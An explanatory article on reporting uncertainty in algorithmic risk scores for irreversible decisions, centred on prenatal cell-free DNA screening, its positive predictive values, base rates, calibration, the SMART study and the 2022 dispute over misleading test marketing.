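# Communicating AI Uncertainty for Irreversible Decisions, with Prenatal Screening as the Main Case

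## What do accuracy, predictive value and calibration mean?

Communicating AI uncertainty means telling people who rely on an algorithm's risk score, diagnosis or answer how likely it is to be wrong. This matters most when a decision can't be reversed. The best documented case is prenatal cell-free DNA screening (NIPT, for noninvasive prenatal testing), which estimates the chance of a fetal chromosomal condition from DNA fragments in the pregnant person's blood. Because NIPT is only a screening test, confirming the condition requires amniocentesis, which samples the fluid around the fetus, or chorionic villus sampling, which takes tissue from the placenta. Oster's *Prenatal Tests and False Positives* recounts newspaper reporting on patients who ended pregnancies before having either test.

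When a test for a rare condition is advertised as "99% accurate", the chance that a positive result is true can be far below 99%, even if the test works as advertised. Someone who reads that figure in a brochure will probably assume the chance is 99%. This confuses one proportion with another, so it helps to see the proportions side by side.

### The two-by-two table

If a later, more certain examination established who really had the condition, each person who took the test would fall into one of four groups.

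| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Test negative | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The standard measures are all ratios of these cells:

- *Sensitivity* is TP / (TP + FN), the share of affected cases that the test flags. Advertisements often call it the "detection rate".
- *Specificity* is TN / (TN + FP), the share of unaffected cases that the test clears.
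- *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is TP / (TP + FP), the share of positive results that are correct.
- *Negative predictive value* (NPV) is TN / (TN + FN), the share of negative results that are correct.
- *Accuracy* is (TP + TN) divided by everyone in the table, the share of all results that are correct.
- The *base rate*, or prevalence, is (TP + FN) divided by everyone in the table: how common the condition is in the group that takes the test.

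A patient with a positive result wants to know the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the proportion of people with positive results who have the condition. It is easily confused with sensitivity, the proportion of people with the condition who test positive, but the two values can differ greatly.

The table's layout shows why. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one column, so adding more unaffected people to the group leaves both unchanged. PPV is calculated across a row, which combines the columns, so it changes with the proportion of people who are affected. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats sensitivity and specificity as generally stable features of a test, and the predictive values as features of the test together with the group that takes it. Sensitivity can still vary with the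 severity of disease. Early disease is harder to tell from health than advanced disease, as *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) points out, so a sensitivity measured on severe cases will be too high for mild ones.

A result is usually called "positive" when a score reaches a cutoff that somebody chose. A lower cutoff catches more affected cases but also flags more unaffected ones, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The right cutoff depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which the table doesn't show.

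### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the probability of the condition after a result from the probability before it. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so a chance of 1 in 100 is odds of 1 to 99. For a positive result the rule is:

odds after the result = odds before the result × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common a positive result is among affected people than among unaffected people. It does not depend on the base rate. The probability is the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds.

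A hypothetical test has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.9%, so its likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. Two groups of 200,000 people take it. The condition affects 1 in 100 people in the first group and 1 in 2,000 in the second. The table gives the expected counts, to the nearest whole person.

| | Base rate 1 in 100 | Base rate 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people | 2,000 | 100 |
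| True positives | 1,980 | 99 |
| False negatives | 20 | 1 |
| Unaffected people | 198,000 | 199,900 |
| False positives | 198 | 200 |
| True negatives | 197,802 | 199,700 |
| PPV | 1,980 of 2,178 (91%) | 99 of 299 (33%) |
| NPV | 99.99% | above 99.99% |
| Accuracy | 99.89% | 99.90% |

The number of false positives is almost the same in both groups, because nearly everyone in each group is unaffected. The number of true positives falls by a factor of twenty, so false positives go from a small share of all positives to two thirds of them.

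Bayes' rule gives the same figures. A positive result multiplies the odds of having the condition by 990. In the first group, the odds rise from 1:99 to 990:99, which is 10:1, or 91%. In the second, they rise from 1:1,999 to 990:1,999, which is about 1:2, or 33%. For any condition rarer than 1 in 991, this test's positive results are more often wrong than right. *Navigating Noninvasive Prenatal Screening for Subchromosomal Abnormalities* (Talati, Hardisty and Vora, 2022) likewise states that in prenatal screening, PPV is low for rare conditions even when specificity is excellent.

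Accuracy does not show any of this, and is even slightly higher in the group where most positives are false. In that group, a sham test that returned "negative" for everybody would be right 1,999 times in 2,000. Its accuracy of 99.95% would be higher than the real test's, even though it would detect no cases. When a condition is rare, accuracy mostly reflects how rare it is. Rarity also partly explains a high NPV, since 99.95% of the second group were unaffected before testing.

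The positive result is still very informative, since it raised a person's chance from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 3. Oster notes that results from real prenatal tests can also be very informative and still leave the condition unlikely. Rules of thumb tend to confuse how much a result changes the probability with how high the probability ends up. For example, Parikh and colleagues reproduce a common guideline that a likelihood ratio above 10 brings a "large and often conclusive" increase. The imaginary test has a ratio of 990, yet its positive results in the second group are far from conclusive.

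The calculation should use the base rate for people like the patient, given everything the doctor already knows. Parikh and colleagues give an example for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, using a prevalence of 2.5% and a nerve scan with a likelihood ratio of 20. If the doctor knows nothing else about the patient, an abnormal scan raises the probability of glaucoma to about 38% (34% without the rounding in their arithmetic). If the patient also has raised eye pressure and a damaged-looking optic disc, the same scan result raises it to nearly 99%, because the odds after each finding become the starting odds for the next.

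Multiplying the ratios in this way works only if the findings do not tend to be wrong together. A damaged-looking disc and a thin nerve layer partly measure the same thing, so multiplying both ratios in full probably overstates the certainty. A confirmatory test is valuable because it examines different material in a different way, whereas running the same blood sample through the same machine again could repeat the original error.

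### Discrimination and calibration

Many AI systems estimate a patient's risk instead of giving a positive or negative result, as a simple test does. A model might put one patient's risk at 80% and another's at 3%. These estimates can be good or bad in two largely unrelated ways.

*Discrimination* is how well the scores separate true cases from false ones, whatever their absolute level. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen affected person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaffected one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, 10 in every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% should have or develop the disease (Van Calster, McLernon and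 colleagues, *Calibration*, 2019).

A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the order of the patients would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. But a woman with a 90% risk would get a reading of 0.9%, and a surgeon who believed it would choose the smaller operation even though she very likely has cancer.

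A system can also be calibrated without being able to distinguish patients who have the condition from those who don't. If the base rate is 0.05%, a system that gave every patient a probability of 0.05%, regardless of their data, would be calibrated, because 0.05% of them would have the condition. Calibration describes groups of cases with the same score, so a calibrated probability can still be a crude estimate for an individual patient. A system that used more information might give one patient 5% and another 0.001%, and also be calibrated.

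Calibration also depends on where people use the system. Suppose a laboratory evaluated the imaginary test in the 1-in-100 group and now prints "91% likely" next to every positive result. That figure is right for that group, but in the 1-in-2,000 group only 33% of positives are true, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity are the same. This is *prevalence shift*, a difference between the base rate where developers built or tested a system and the base rate where people use it. The 2019 *Calibration* paper describes the same effect in prediction models generally, which tend to overestimate risk when people move them from a setting with much disease to one with less.

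### What "confidence" can refer to

A system's "confidence" can mean at least three things. It can mean average accuracy, which is how often the system is right over all the cases it sees. It can also mean the probability that a particular output is right, or how sure that output sounds.

All of them can appear in a single report. For example, someone in the 1-in-2,000 group might receive a report from the imaginary test that reads, "Condition detected. This test is more than 99% accurate." The second sentence is true because the test's average accuracy is 99.9%, but the probability that this result is right is 33%. The word "detected" also suggests that there is no doubt. The wording makes it easy for a reader to apply the 99% figure to their own result, even though the report contains no false statement.

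A *confidence score* is meant to indicate how likely a particular output is to be correct. The PPV is much closer to what the patient wants than accuracy is, but it averages over all positives, and a borderline positive deserves less belief than an overwhelming one. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes confidence scores as a way to help people decide case by case when to trust an AI system and when to rely on their own knowledge. It calls this aim "trust calibration", which means that people's reliance on the system should match its reliability. This is different from the calibration of the scores themselves, but it depends on it. If a score is not calibrated for the cases at hand, it looks specific to the case but gives the wrong probability.

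An output's wording determines how sure it sounds, whether or not it is true. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this assertiveness, and its rating instructions contrast "This is certainly the case" with "This might be the case." A language model, a program that generates text, also assigns internal probabilities to the possible answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the confidence score a model outputs when prompted, the probability it assigns internally to its answer, and how often such answers are correct. A model can output a score of 9 out of 10 while its internal probability is much lower. The two numbers can also agree perfectly and both be too high, so only a comparison with actual outcomes tests the calibration of either one.

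### Irreversible decisions

With most decisions, misreading a probability wastes some time and money before somebody notices and corrects the mistake. An irreversible decision can't be corrected this way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) warns that irreversibility is hard to define, because time runs one way and even an afternoon of tennis can't be undone. People usually mean an effect after which returning to the earlier state is impossible, or nearly so, on the timescale that matters. Whether an effect can be reversed often depends on how much money people would spend to reverse it, so there may be no sharp line between reversible and irreversible effects. Permanence alone doesn't justify special caution either, since even losing a wisdom tooth is permanent.

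A workable definition is that a decision based on an algorithm's output is irreversible if nobody can undo its main consequence when the information behind it proves wrong. Ending a pregnancy and removing a healthy organ are irreversible in this sense, but ordering another scan generally is not. Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversible loss, in which the thing lost is unique and no payment or substitute is equivalent to it. That meaning also fits the prenatal case, because a later pregnancy is not equivalent to the one that ended.

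Waiting keeps an option open, and new information may make that option valuable. The *decision threshold*, the probability above which acting has a better expected outcome than not acting, determines how much certainty to require before giving the option up. But waiting is not always safe, because delay can also have permanent effects. A tumour may spread while the doctor waits for a clearer image. A pregnancy continues while the laboratory works, some choices available in one month are gone in the next, and doing nothing ends in a birth, which is as irreversible as a termination. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that in public regulation irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides, and the precaution itself may cause one. The same is true of confirmatory tests that use invasive sampling, which carries some risk of miscarriage, so the procedure that protects a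 patient from acting on a false positive can itself end a healthy pregnancy.

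## How can a prenatal test be over 99% accurate and wrong in most of its positive results?

For some rare conditions, NIPT performs much like the imaginary test in the 1-in-2,000 group. Almost everyone gets a correct result, because almost everyone is unaffected and tests negative, but most positive results are wrong. This is partly because of low base rates and partly because the laboratory measures DNA from the placenta mixed with a much larger amount of the mother's own DNA.

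### From a blood sample to a risk score

Blood plasma contains short fragments of DNA released by dying cells. In pregnancy, most of these fragments are the mother's, but usually 4% to 20% come from the placenta, according to *Prenatal Screening and Diagnostic Considerations for 22q11.2 Microdeletions*. Geneticists call this share the *fetal fraction*. Although it comes from the placenta, it usually shows the same chromosomes as the fetus, because both grow from the same fertilized egg. The laboratory reads millions of fragments from both sources together and looks for a small distortion in the mixture.

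One way to find the distortion is to count DNA fragments. *Causes of discordance between noninvasive prenatal testing and fetal chromosomal status* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hospital in Ganzhou, China, does this. The sequencer reads at least 3.5 million distinct fragments per sample. Software matches each one to its place in the human genome, then calculates the percentage that comes from a given chromosome. The next step, as *Cell-free DNA screening for trisomies 21, 18, and 13* (Sun, Ying and colleagues, 2025) explains, is to compare that percentage with those from a control group of normal samples. The difference, measured in standard deviations, is the *Z-score*, and a Z-score above 3 counts as a positive result.

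In Down syndrome (trisomy 21), the fetus has three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two. If the fetal fraction is f, the mother contributes 2(1 − f) copies' worth of fragments and the placenta contributes 3f, for a total of 2 + f, compared with 2 in a normal pregnancy. At a fetal fraction of 10%, chromosome 21 therefore yields only 5% more fragments than usual. This excess is still easy to detect in a sample of 3.5 million fragments. Roughly 45,000 of them normally come from chromosome 21, so the excess is about 2,250, while the random variation in such a count is about 210 (the square root of 45,000).

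A *microdeletion*, a small missing piece of a chromosome, is much harder to detect by counting fragments. The most common one, at 22q11.2 on chromosome 22, typically removes about 3 million of the genome's 3 billion letters. Only about 3,500 fragments come from a stretch of that length. If the fetus lacks one copy of it, about 175 fragments disappear. Random variation has a standard deviation of about 60 fragments, so the signal is only about three standard deviations even under ideal conditions. *Validity and Utility of Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing for Copy Number Variations* (Zaninović, Bašković and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review, includes a study that sequenced 3.5 million fragments per sample and found 93% of deletions and duplications longer than 5 million letters, but only about 1% of shorter ones. Sequencing more fragments per sample improves detection.

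Natera, a large American test maker, uses genotyping instead. Its laboratory reads selected positions where people commonly differ by one letter. Where both of the mother's copies have the same letter, the fetus sometimes inherits a different one from the father, which appears in a few percent of the fragments. If the fetus lacks the father's copy of a region, these letters are missing throughout that region. A missing maternal copy changes the proportions of the letters in a different way. Software calculates a risk by comparing the observed pattern with those expected with and without a deletion.

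Someone then has to choose a cutoff. *Cell-free DNA screening for prenatal detection of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome* (Dar, Jacobsson and colleagues, 2022) reports that Natera's laboratory classed any risk of at least 1 in 100 as "high risk". *Performance of a targeted cell-free DNA prenatal test for 22q11.2 deletion* (Bevilacqua, Jani and colleagues, 2021) reports that a competing test from Roche labelled any score of 1% or more "high probability". A low cutoff is reasonable for a screening test, but few patients would guess that "high probability" can mean 1%.

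Software produces the result by turning sequenced fragments into a score and comparing it with a cutoff, without anyone looking at the fetus's chromosomes. The counting method uses ordinary statistics. Natera's newer version, sold as Panorama AI, is closer to what people now mean by AI. In *SMART Study Data for Aneuploidy and 22q Unblinded* (2020), the company announced it as an "artificial intelligence-based" platform that uses deep neural networks and data from more than 2 million earlier tests.

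### Biological causes of false positives

Some false positives are chance fluctuations in the counts. In others, the laboratory correctly detects abnormal DNA that didn't come from the fetus.

Qi and colleagues looked for the cause of 20 false positives for trisomies 21, 18 and 13, each of which involves an extra copy of the numbered chromosome:

- In seven pregnancies there was evidence of a *vanished twin*, a second embryo that died early and left DNA in the mother's blood.
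- Five mothers had an extra chromosome 21 themselves, in all or some of their cells.
- In three, the placenta contained abnormal cells that the fetus did not have, which is called *confined placental mosaicism*.
- In two, the fetus had inherited both copies of chromosome 13 from one parent. It had probably started with three copies and lost one, while the placenta kept all three.
- In the last three, the placenta was normal, and chance is the likeliest explanation.

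These proportions are a rough guide. The hospital recorded 107 false positives after invasive testing, but the researchers could investigate only those for which they had extra evidence. They obtained placental tissue in six cases.

The mother's own DNA matters even more for 22q11.2, because the deletion's effects can be so mild that an adult doesn't know she has it. Zaninović and colleagues cite a study in which 20 of 32 detected deletions had a maternal contribution. The case report *A Diagnosis of Maternal 22q Duplication and Mosaic Deletion* describes a woman who learned of her own chromosomal variants through prenatal screening. The fetus may have inherited the mother's deletion, so a positive result isn't always false, but the blood test alone may not show whether it did.

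These errors tend to recur if the laboratory repeats the test, because the misleading DNA is still in the blood. They can also occur when the signal is very strong. In the Ganzhou data, four of the false positives had Z-scores between 72 and 81, while the correct positives for Down syndrome averaged about 18. All four came from mothers who had Down syndrome themselves. Amniocentesis avoids most of these errors because it collects cells from the fetus. Chorionic villus sampling takes placental tissue, so placental mosaicism can occasionally cause errors there too.

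### The SMART study

The best evidence on how these errors add up for a microdeletion comes from SMART, a 2022 study by Dar and colleagues of Natera's test for the 22q11.2 deletion. This deletion causes DiGeorge syndrome, whose features include heart defects, developmental delay, immune problems and a raised risk of schizophrenia. SMART was designed to check every pregnancy, whereas earlier studies of screening in ordinary clinical use had mostly checked only the positive results, which gives a PPV but reveals little about missed cases.

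The researchers enrolled 20,887 women at 21 centres in six countries between 2015 and 2019. After the births, an independent laboratory tested the babies' DNA, mostly from dried blood spots, without knowing the screening results. In a few cases the researchers used a genetic test that doctors had already done. The researchers had a genetic outcome for 18,289 pregnancies. In 275 of these the screening test gave no usable result even after a second blood sample, which left 18,014 screening results to check against the genetic outcomes.

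| | Deletion present | Deletion absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 9 | 29 | 38 |
| Low risk | 3 | 17,973 | 17,976 |
| Total | 12 | 18,002 | 18,014 |

The test gave 9 + 17,973 = 17,982 people a correct result, so its accuracy was 99.8%. Its specificity was also 99.8%. But only 9 of the 38 high-risk results were correct, a PPV of 23.7%. The test also missed 3 of the 12 affected pregnancies, so its sensitivity was 75%.

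Before the test, the odds of a deletion were 12 to 18,002, or about 1 to 1,500. A high-risk result was about 466 times more common in affected pregnancies (75%) than in unaffected ones (0.161%). By Bayes' rule, multiplying the initial odds by 466 gives the odds of a deletion after a high-risk result, which are 466 to 1,500, or a probability of 23.7%.

As with the imaginary test, a sham test that told everybody "low risk" would have been more accurate than the real one. It would have been right 18,002 times, or 99.9% of the time, and made 12 errors, while the real test made 32.

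The deletion's rarity also explains much of the high NPV of 99.98%, because 99.93% of the pregnancies were unaffected. A low-risk result reduced the chance of a deletion from about 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 6,000, which is useful but modest compared with the increase after a high-risk result.

Even in a study of this size, the PPV is based on few cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 40%, and the interval for sensitivity runs from 43% to 94%. The PPV of 24% may also be too high for a woman with no earlier sign of a problem. In four of the nine correctly flagged pregnancies, ultrasound had shown a heart defect before the blood test. Without those four, about 34 positive results remain, of which 5 were correct, or 15%.

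### The updated algorithm

After enrolment ended, Natera's laboratory developed the new version of its algorithm and ran it on the SMART pregnancies. The new version flagged 19 as high risk, 10 of them correctly, which raised the PPV to 52.6%. It missed two cases instead of three. When Natera began using the new version, it announced that PPV had improved "from 24% to 53%" (Natera, 2021).

The confidence interval for the new PPV runs from 29% to 76%, so the test's positives could be mostly wrong, or right about three times in four. False alarms fell from 29 to 9, which is unlikely to be chance, but the evidence for better detection is only one additional case.

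The people running the new algorithm did not know the pregnancy outcomes, which made it harder to tune the algorithm to the right answers. But this was a reanalysis of one group of women, and a second large group would better test whether the 53% can be repeated. The whole improvement also can't be credited to AI, because the update included deeper sequencing of samples that first came up as high risk.

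Natera funded the study. Three authors worked for the company and held its stock or options, and a fourth was a consultant who also held stock. As safeguards, a data centre at George Washington University matched the test results with the outcomes and analysed them, and the academic investigators had a majority vote on design and interpretation. The abstract also includes the 23.7% figure, which is unfavourable to Natera. The funding is a better reason to want independent replication than to dismiss the numbers.

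### How the study group changes the PPV

Published PPVs for the 22q11.2 deletion range from about 20% to 98%, according to *High positive predictive value of 22q11.2 microdeletion screening* (Hammer, Pierson and colleagues, 2024), a poster from the test maker Myriad Genetics. Tests differ in quality, but much of this range can come from which pregnancies each study included.

Bevilacqua and colleagues, several of whom worked for Roche, evaluated the company's test on 735 blood samples. About half came from pregnancies in which the fetus had a heart abnormality, and the rest from a sample bank. The researchers chose this mixture because an ordinary group of that size would probably have contained one affected pregnancy or none. Their group contained 46, a base rate of 6.3%. The test flagged 32 of the 46 affected pregnancies (a sensitivity of 69.6%) and none of the 689 unaffected ones. Every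 positive result was correct, so the observed PPV was 100%.

The paper itself explains that this figure would not carry over to general screening. The authors recalculated the PPV for a base rate of 1 in 1,000, using two assumptions about specificity. In 100,000 such pregnancies there would be 100 affected ones, and the test would flag about 70:

| Specificity | Correct positives | False positives | PPV |
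|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 70 | 500 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 70 | 100 | 41% |

They needed two assumptions because 689 unaffected pregnancies are too few to measure a very small error rate. If the true false-positive rate were 0.1%, a study of this size would have no false positives about half the time. For a rare condition, though, raising the false-positive rate from 0% to 0.1% lowers the PPV from 100% to 41%. The study group's high base rate inflated the PPV, and the small number of unaffected pregnancies hid how far it might fall.

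The base rate for the general population is uncertain. *Cross-Sectional Survey of Obstetrical Providers' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Use* gives estimates of 1 in 992 fetuses and 1 in 2,148 live births. With the sensitivity and specificity of the original SMART algorithm, the first estimate implies a PPV of 32% and the second 18%, so a laboratory that prints a PPV on its reports has to choose between them.

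A test for a rare condition can still have a high PPV. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of non-invasive prenatal screening for 15q11q13 copy number variations*, studied 90,693 pregnancies at a hospital in Shenzhen, China. They looked at deletions and duplications in a region of chromosome 15 linked to Prader-Willi and Angelman syndromes, two rare developmental disorders. The test flagged 11 pregnancies. Nine of the women had a confirmatory test, which confirmed the finding in eight, a PPV of 89%. If both untested results were false, the PPV would be 73%. Even then, there would be three false positives in some 90,000 pregnancies, about a fiftieth of the rate in SMART.

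Most of the changes in the Shenzhen study were at least 5 million DNA letters long, which makes them easier to detect than the typical 22q11.2 deletion. The test may also have achieved so few false alarms by missing many cases. The researchers did not check the negative results, so nobody knows what share of cases the test caught.

### The dispute of 2022

In January 2022 the *New York Times* published an analysis by Sarah Kliff and Aatish Bhatia of five microdeletion tests. It calculated that about 85% of their positive results were wrong. AALNC's *When They Warn of Rare Disorders, These Prenatal Tests Are Usually Wrong*, a summary of the article for legal nurse consultants, lists the figures for each test:

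| Condition | Share of positive results that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Prader-Willi and Angelman syndromes | 93% |
| Wolf-Hirschhorn syndrome | 86% |
| 1p36 deletion | 84% |
| DiGeorge syndrome (22q11.2 deletion) | 81% |
| Cri-du-chat syndrome | 80% |

These numbers are easy to misreport. The AALNC summary calls the 93% a "false-positive rate", a term that normally means the share of *unaffected* people whom a test flags. In SMART that rate was 0.16%. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Inaccurate Prenatal Tests Can Harm Expectant Parents, But Stronger Oversight Can Help* (2022) states that the tests can return false positive results "80% to 93% of the time", which sounds as if they flag most healthy pregnancies. Like mistaking accuracy for PPV, this wording confuses two different measures, but it understates the test's accuracy instead of overstating the reliability of a positive result.

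According to the laboratory-medicine magazine CLN, the article contrasted its figures with brochures that called the tests "reliable" and "highly accurate" and offered "total confidence". In April 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued a public warning titled *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results*. The agency quoted similar phrases, including "peace of mind", and expressed concern that sound evidence might not support them. At the time, it had not authorized any of these tests, and it was aware of patients who had ended pregnancies based on the screening result alone.

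In a review of published studies, the FDA found that about 90% of positive results for Down syndrome were correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV). For microdeletions, the PPV ranged from about 2% to 30% depending on the condition, with DiGeorge syndrome at the top of that range. The FDA also found that more than 99.9% of negative results were correct (the negative predictive value, or NPV), and concluded that the tests generally perform well for ruling out chromosomal disorders.

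Within days of the article, Natera's *Recent New York Times Coverage* (2022) objected to the newspaper's summary of it, which said that Natera's screenings "were incorrect about 85% of the time". The company countered that the test is "accurate in > 99% of cases", citing 17,982 correct results out of 18,014 in SMART. Natera was right that the summary was false as written, since the 85% applies only to positive results, and the newspaper revised it. But the company's accuracy figure doesn't answer the criticism, which was about PPV.

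Natera made a better argument when it compared its PPVs with those of the older *serum screening*, which measures proteins and hormones in the mother's blood. Doctors had used serum screening routinely for decades, and its PPV for chromosomal conditions is about 3% to 5%. At that PPV, 20 to 33 women who test positive would need an invasive procedure to find one affected pregnancy, compared with about four with the original SMART algorithm. Each procedure carries a small risk of miscarriage, so needing fewer of them is a real advantage.

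The comparison is a weaker defence of how companies presented the results. Serum screening reports typically give a risk such as 1 in 200, which is hard to mistake for a diagnosis. Readers can easily take a leaflet about a 99% detection rate for a diagnosis, as both the doctor and the patient apparently did in a case that WGBH's *Oversold and misunderstood* (2014) describes.

Natera also stressed how much a positive result changes the risk. In its example, a woman's chance of carrying a fetus with the 22q11.2 deletion rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2. The 1 in 2 figure is based on the updated algorithm's 19 positive results; for the version SMART's participants received, it was about 1 in 4. With either version, a positive result gives a very small group of women a strong reason to consider amniocentesis. For cri-du-chat syndrome, Natera put the risk at 1 in 20,000 before the test and 1 in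 19 after a positive result. That is a thousandfold increase, but 18 of 19 women who get this result still have an unaffected fetus.

Finding these conditions early can have medical benefits. Natera said in its statement that families of children with the 22q11.2 deletion spend an average of 4.7 years looking for a diagnosis. Parents who know before the birth can choose a hospital that performs heart surgery on newborns, and doctors can treat low calcium promptly. For parents who would use the information this way, the test may be worth the risk of a false alarm that amniocentesis then rules out. The company added that it prints each condition's PPV on the patient's report and recommends a confirmatory test.

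Some specialists thought the word "wrong" was unfair to a screening test, whose purpose is to select people for further testing. Katie Stoll, a genetic counsellor who directs the Genetic Support Foundation, told CLN that the article had received "a lot of criticism" for using it. She defended the article, arguing that reports often make the condition sound certain, so a patient whose amniocentesis then comes back normal does feel that the screening was wrong. Mary Norton, the senior author of the SMART paper, said in AAMC's *Prenatal screenings can lead to false positives, heightened anxiety* that "the test itself is very good" and that the biggest problem was that patients and doctors didn't fully understand its limits.

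The two positions are compatible because a result can be useful for selecting patients and still be reported to them in a misleading way. Glenn Palomaki, a Brown University professor of pathology and laboratory medicine whom CLN interviewed, wanted laboratories to write "screen positive" because few doctors would restate that as "the baby has the condition".

Disability advocates raised a different objection. Trist (2022), writing for the advocacy group Rehumanize International, accepted the error figures but called the article ableist. Treating only the false positives as tragedies does imply that the true positives are not. This dispute is about the value of screening, so PPV figures cannot resolve it.

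### Figures and guidance from 2025 and 2026

The pattern is not confined to microdeletions. Two recent studies from Chinese hospitals report PPVs for the three trisomies that standard NIPT covers:

| Condition | Sun and colleagues (2025) | Qi and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trisomy 21 (Down syndrome) | 75% | 84% |
| Trisomy 18 (Edwards syndrome) | 45% | 56% |
| Trisomy 13 (Patau syndrome) | 18% | 5% |

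The figures for trisomy 13 are very uncertain, since the 5% comes from 2 correct results out of 42. Some of the PPVs are probably also too low. In the Ganzhou study, 77 women with positive results ended their pregnancies without a chromosome test because the fetus had died or had multiple malformations. Many of those results were probably correct, but the calculation leaves them out.

*Outcomes of pregnancies that screened positive for sex chromosome aneuploidy* found an overall PPV of 42% for unusual numbers of X or Y chromosomes, and 28% for Turner syndrome, in which a girl has only one complete X chromosome. Many standard NIPT packages include these conditions, so a patient can receive a positive result that is more likely wrong than right without ordering any of the extras that, according to ProPublica's *Pregnant?*, companies sell as "premium" or "advanced" options.

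The Ganzhou data also show the effect of the base rate within a single hospital. Down syndrome is more common in the pregnancies of older women, and a positive result for it was correct in 91% of women aged 35 or over but in 79% of younger women. The positives were correct in 95% of women whose earlier serum test had indicated a high risk, but in only 6 of 11 women whose serum test had indicated a low risk. The laboratory method and the cutoff were the same for all these women. *Prenatal diagnostic outcomes and positive predictive values in 1,326 pregnancies* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also compares PPVs by age, ultrasound findings and Z-score, at a hospital in Hebei.

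Professional bodies agree on NIPT for the three trisomies but disagree about 22q11.2. In 2022, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics conditionally recommended that doctors offer all patients screening for this deletion. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine (SMFM), which represents specialists in high-risk pregnancy, is more cautious. *Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine Consult Series #74* (Rink, Dugoff and Kuller, 2025) advises against routine screening of the general population for any microdeletion, and says that patients who still want the 22q11.2 test should have it only after counselling. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists endorsed this guidance.

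For people who want to know about missing or duplicated pieces of chromosomes, SMFM recommends offering a diagnostic test instead of the blood screen. It can check all the chromosomes for these changes, including many that NIPT panels don't cover, and its positive results are far more reliable. But everyone who chooses it has an invasive procedure, which nearly all of them could have avoided by having the blood screen first.

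## What did patients and doctors do with unconfirmed results?

Most people with a positive NIPT result have a confirmatory test before deciding what to do. At five Chinese hospitals, between 83% and 96% of women with a positive result for trisomy 21, 18 or 13 did so. The 83% comes from *Expanded noninvasive prenatal testing for fetal aneuploidy and copy number variations* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed 24,702 tests in Xiamen. The 96% comes from *Performance of expanded non-invasive prenatal testing for fetal aneuploidies* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which followed 23,116 in Jiangxi province. The remaining women had only the screening result, sometimes with an ultrasound scan, and many of them ended the pregnancy.

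### The wait for a confirmatory test

NIPT works from about week 10 of pregnancy. Doctors can perform chorionic villus sampling from roughly week 10 to week 13 and amniocentesis from about week 16. The detailed ultrasound scan, which can show heart defects and other malformations, comes near week 20. A woman with a positive result in week 11 can have chorionic villus sampling almost at once, but it may repeat an error that comes from the placenta. If she prefers amniocentesis, she waits about five weeks for the procedure and then longer for the laboratory result.

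ProPublica's 2022 investigation of the screening industry, which The Hospitalist republished, describes one such wait. Kristina, a 30-year-old in Texas, had a positive screening result for Down syndrome in 2016. She waited five weeks for an amniocentesis and its result. Meanwhile, she looked up abortion providers and cemeteries, chose a burial place and bought a blanket to bury the baby in. Her son did not have Down syndrome.

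Julia, a 33-year-old in Mississippi, also had to consider money and the law. She took the test mainly to learn the baby's sex, and an optional extra panel came back positive for trisomy 16, which is very rare and usually fatal. Her amniocentesis was at 17 weeks, and the result could take another four weeks. By then Mississippi law would no longer have allowed her to end the pregnancy, so she booked an abortion in Florida, where the limit was then 24 weeks. She and her husband seriously considered cancelling the amniocentesis to save money for the trip, but they went ahead with it. The result was normal, and she gave birth to a healthy daughter.

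Legal limits have since tightened. The Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, letting each state set its own limit. Mississippi then banned nearly all abortions. Florida lowered its limit to 15 weeks in 2022 and to six weeks in May 2024, with an exception for fatal fetal abnormalities. About a dozen states had near-total bans by 2025. A limit of 12 or 15 weeks leaves time for a screening result but usually not for an amniocentesis result, so it encourages patients to decide quickly. A six-week limit falls before NIPT works. Patients in those states generally have to travel to end a pregnancy, and the longer they wait for confirmation, the fewer states they can go to.

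Fear of miscarriage is another reason to avoid the confirmatory test. Labcorp, a large American laboratory company, warned in its marketing that diagnostic tests "can cause miscarriages". The risk is small. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Prenatal Diagnosis and Pregnancy Decisions of 767 Singleton Pregnancies*, cite a figure of 0.11% for amniocentesis, or about 1 in 900. At their hospital in Guangxi, in southwest China, 46% of the positive results for trisomy 18 that doctors checked were false. If a woman would end the pregnancy on a positive result, skipping amniocentesis is therefore far riskier to a healthy fetus than having it. Declining the test is reasonable if she would continue the pregnancy in any case, because she would be taking a small risk only for information.

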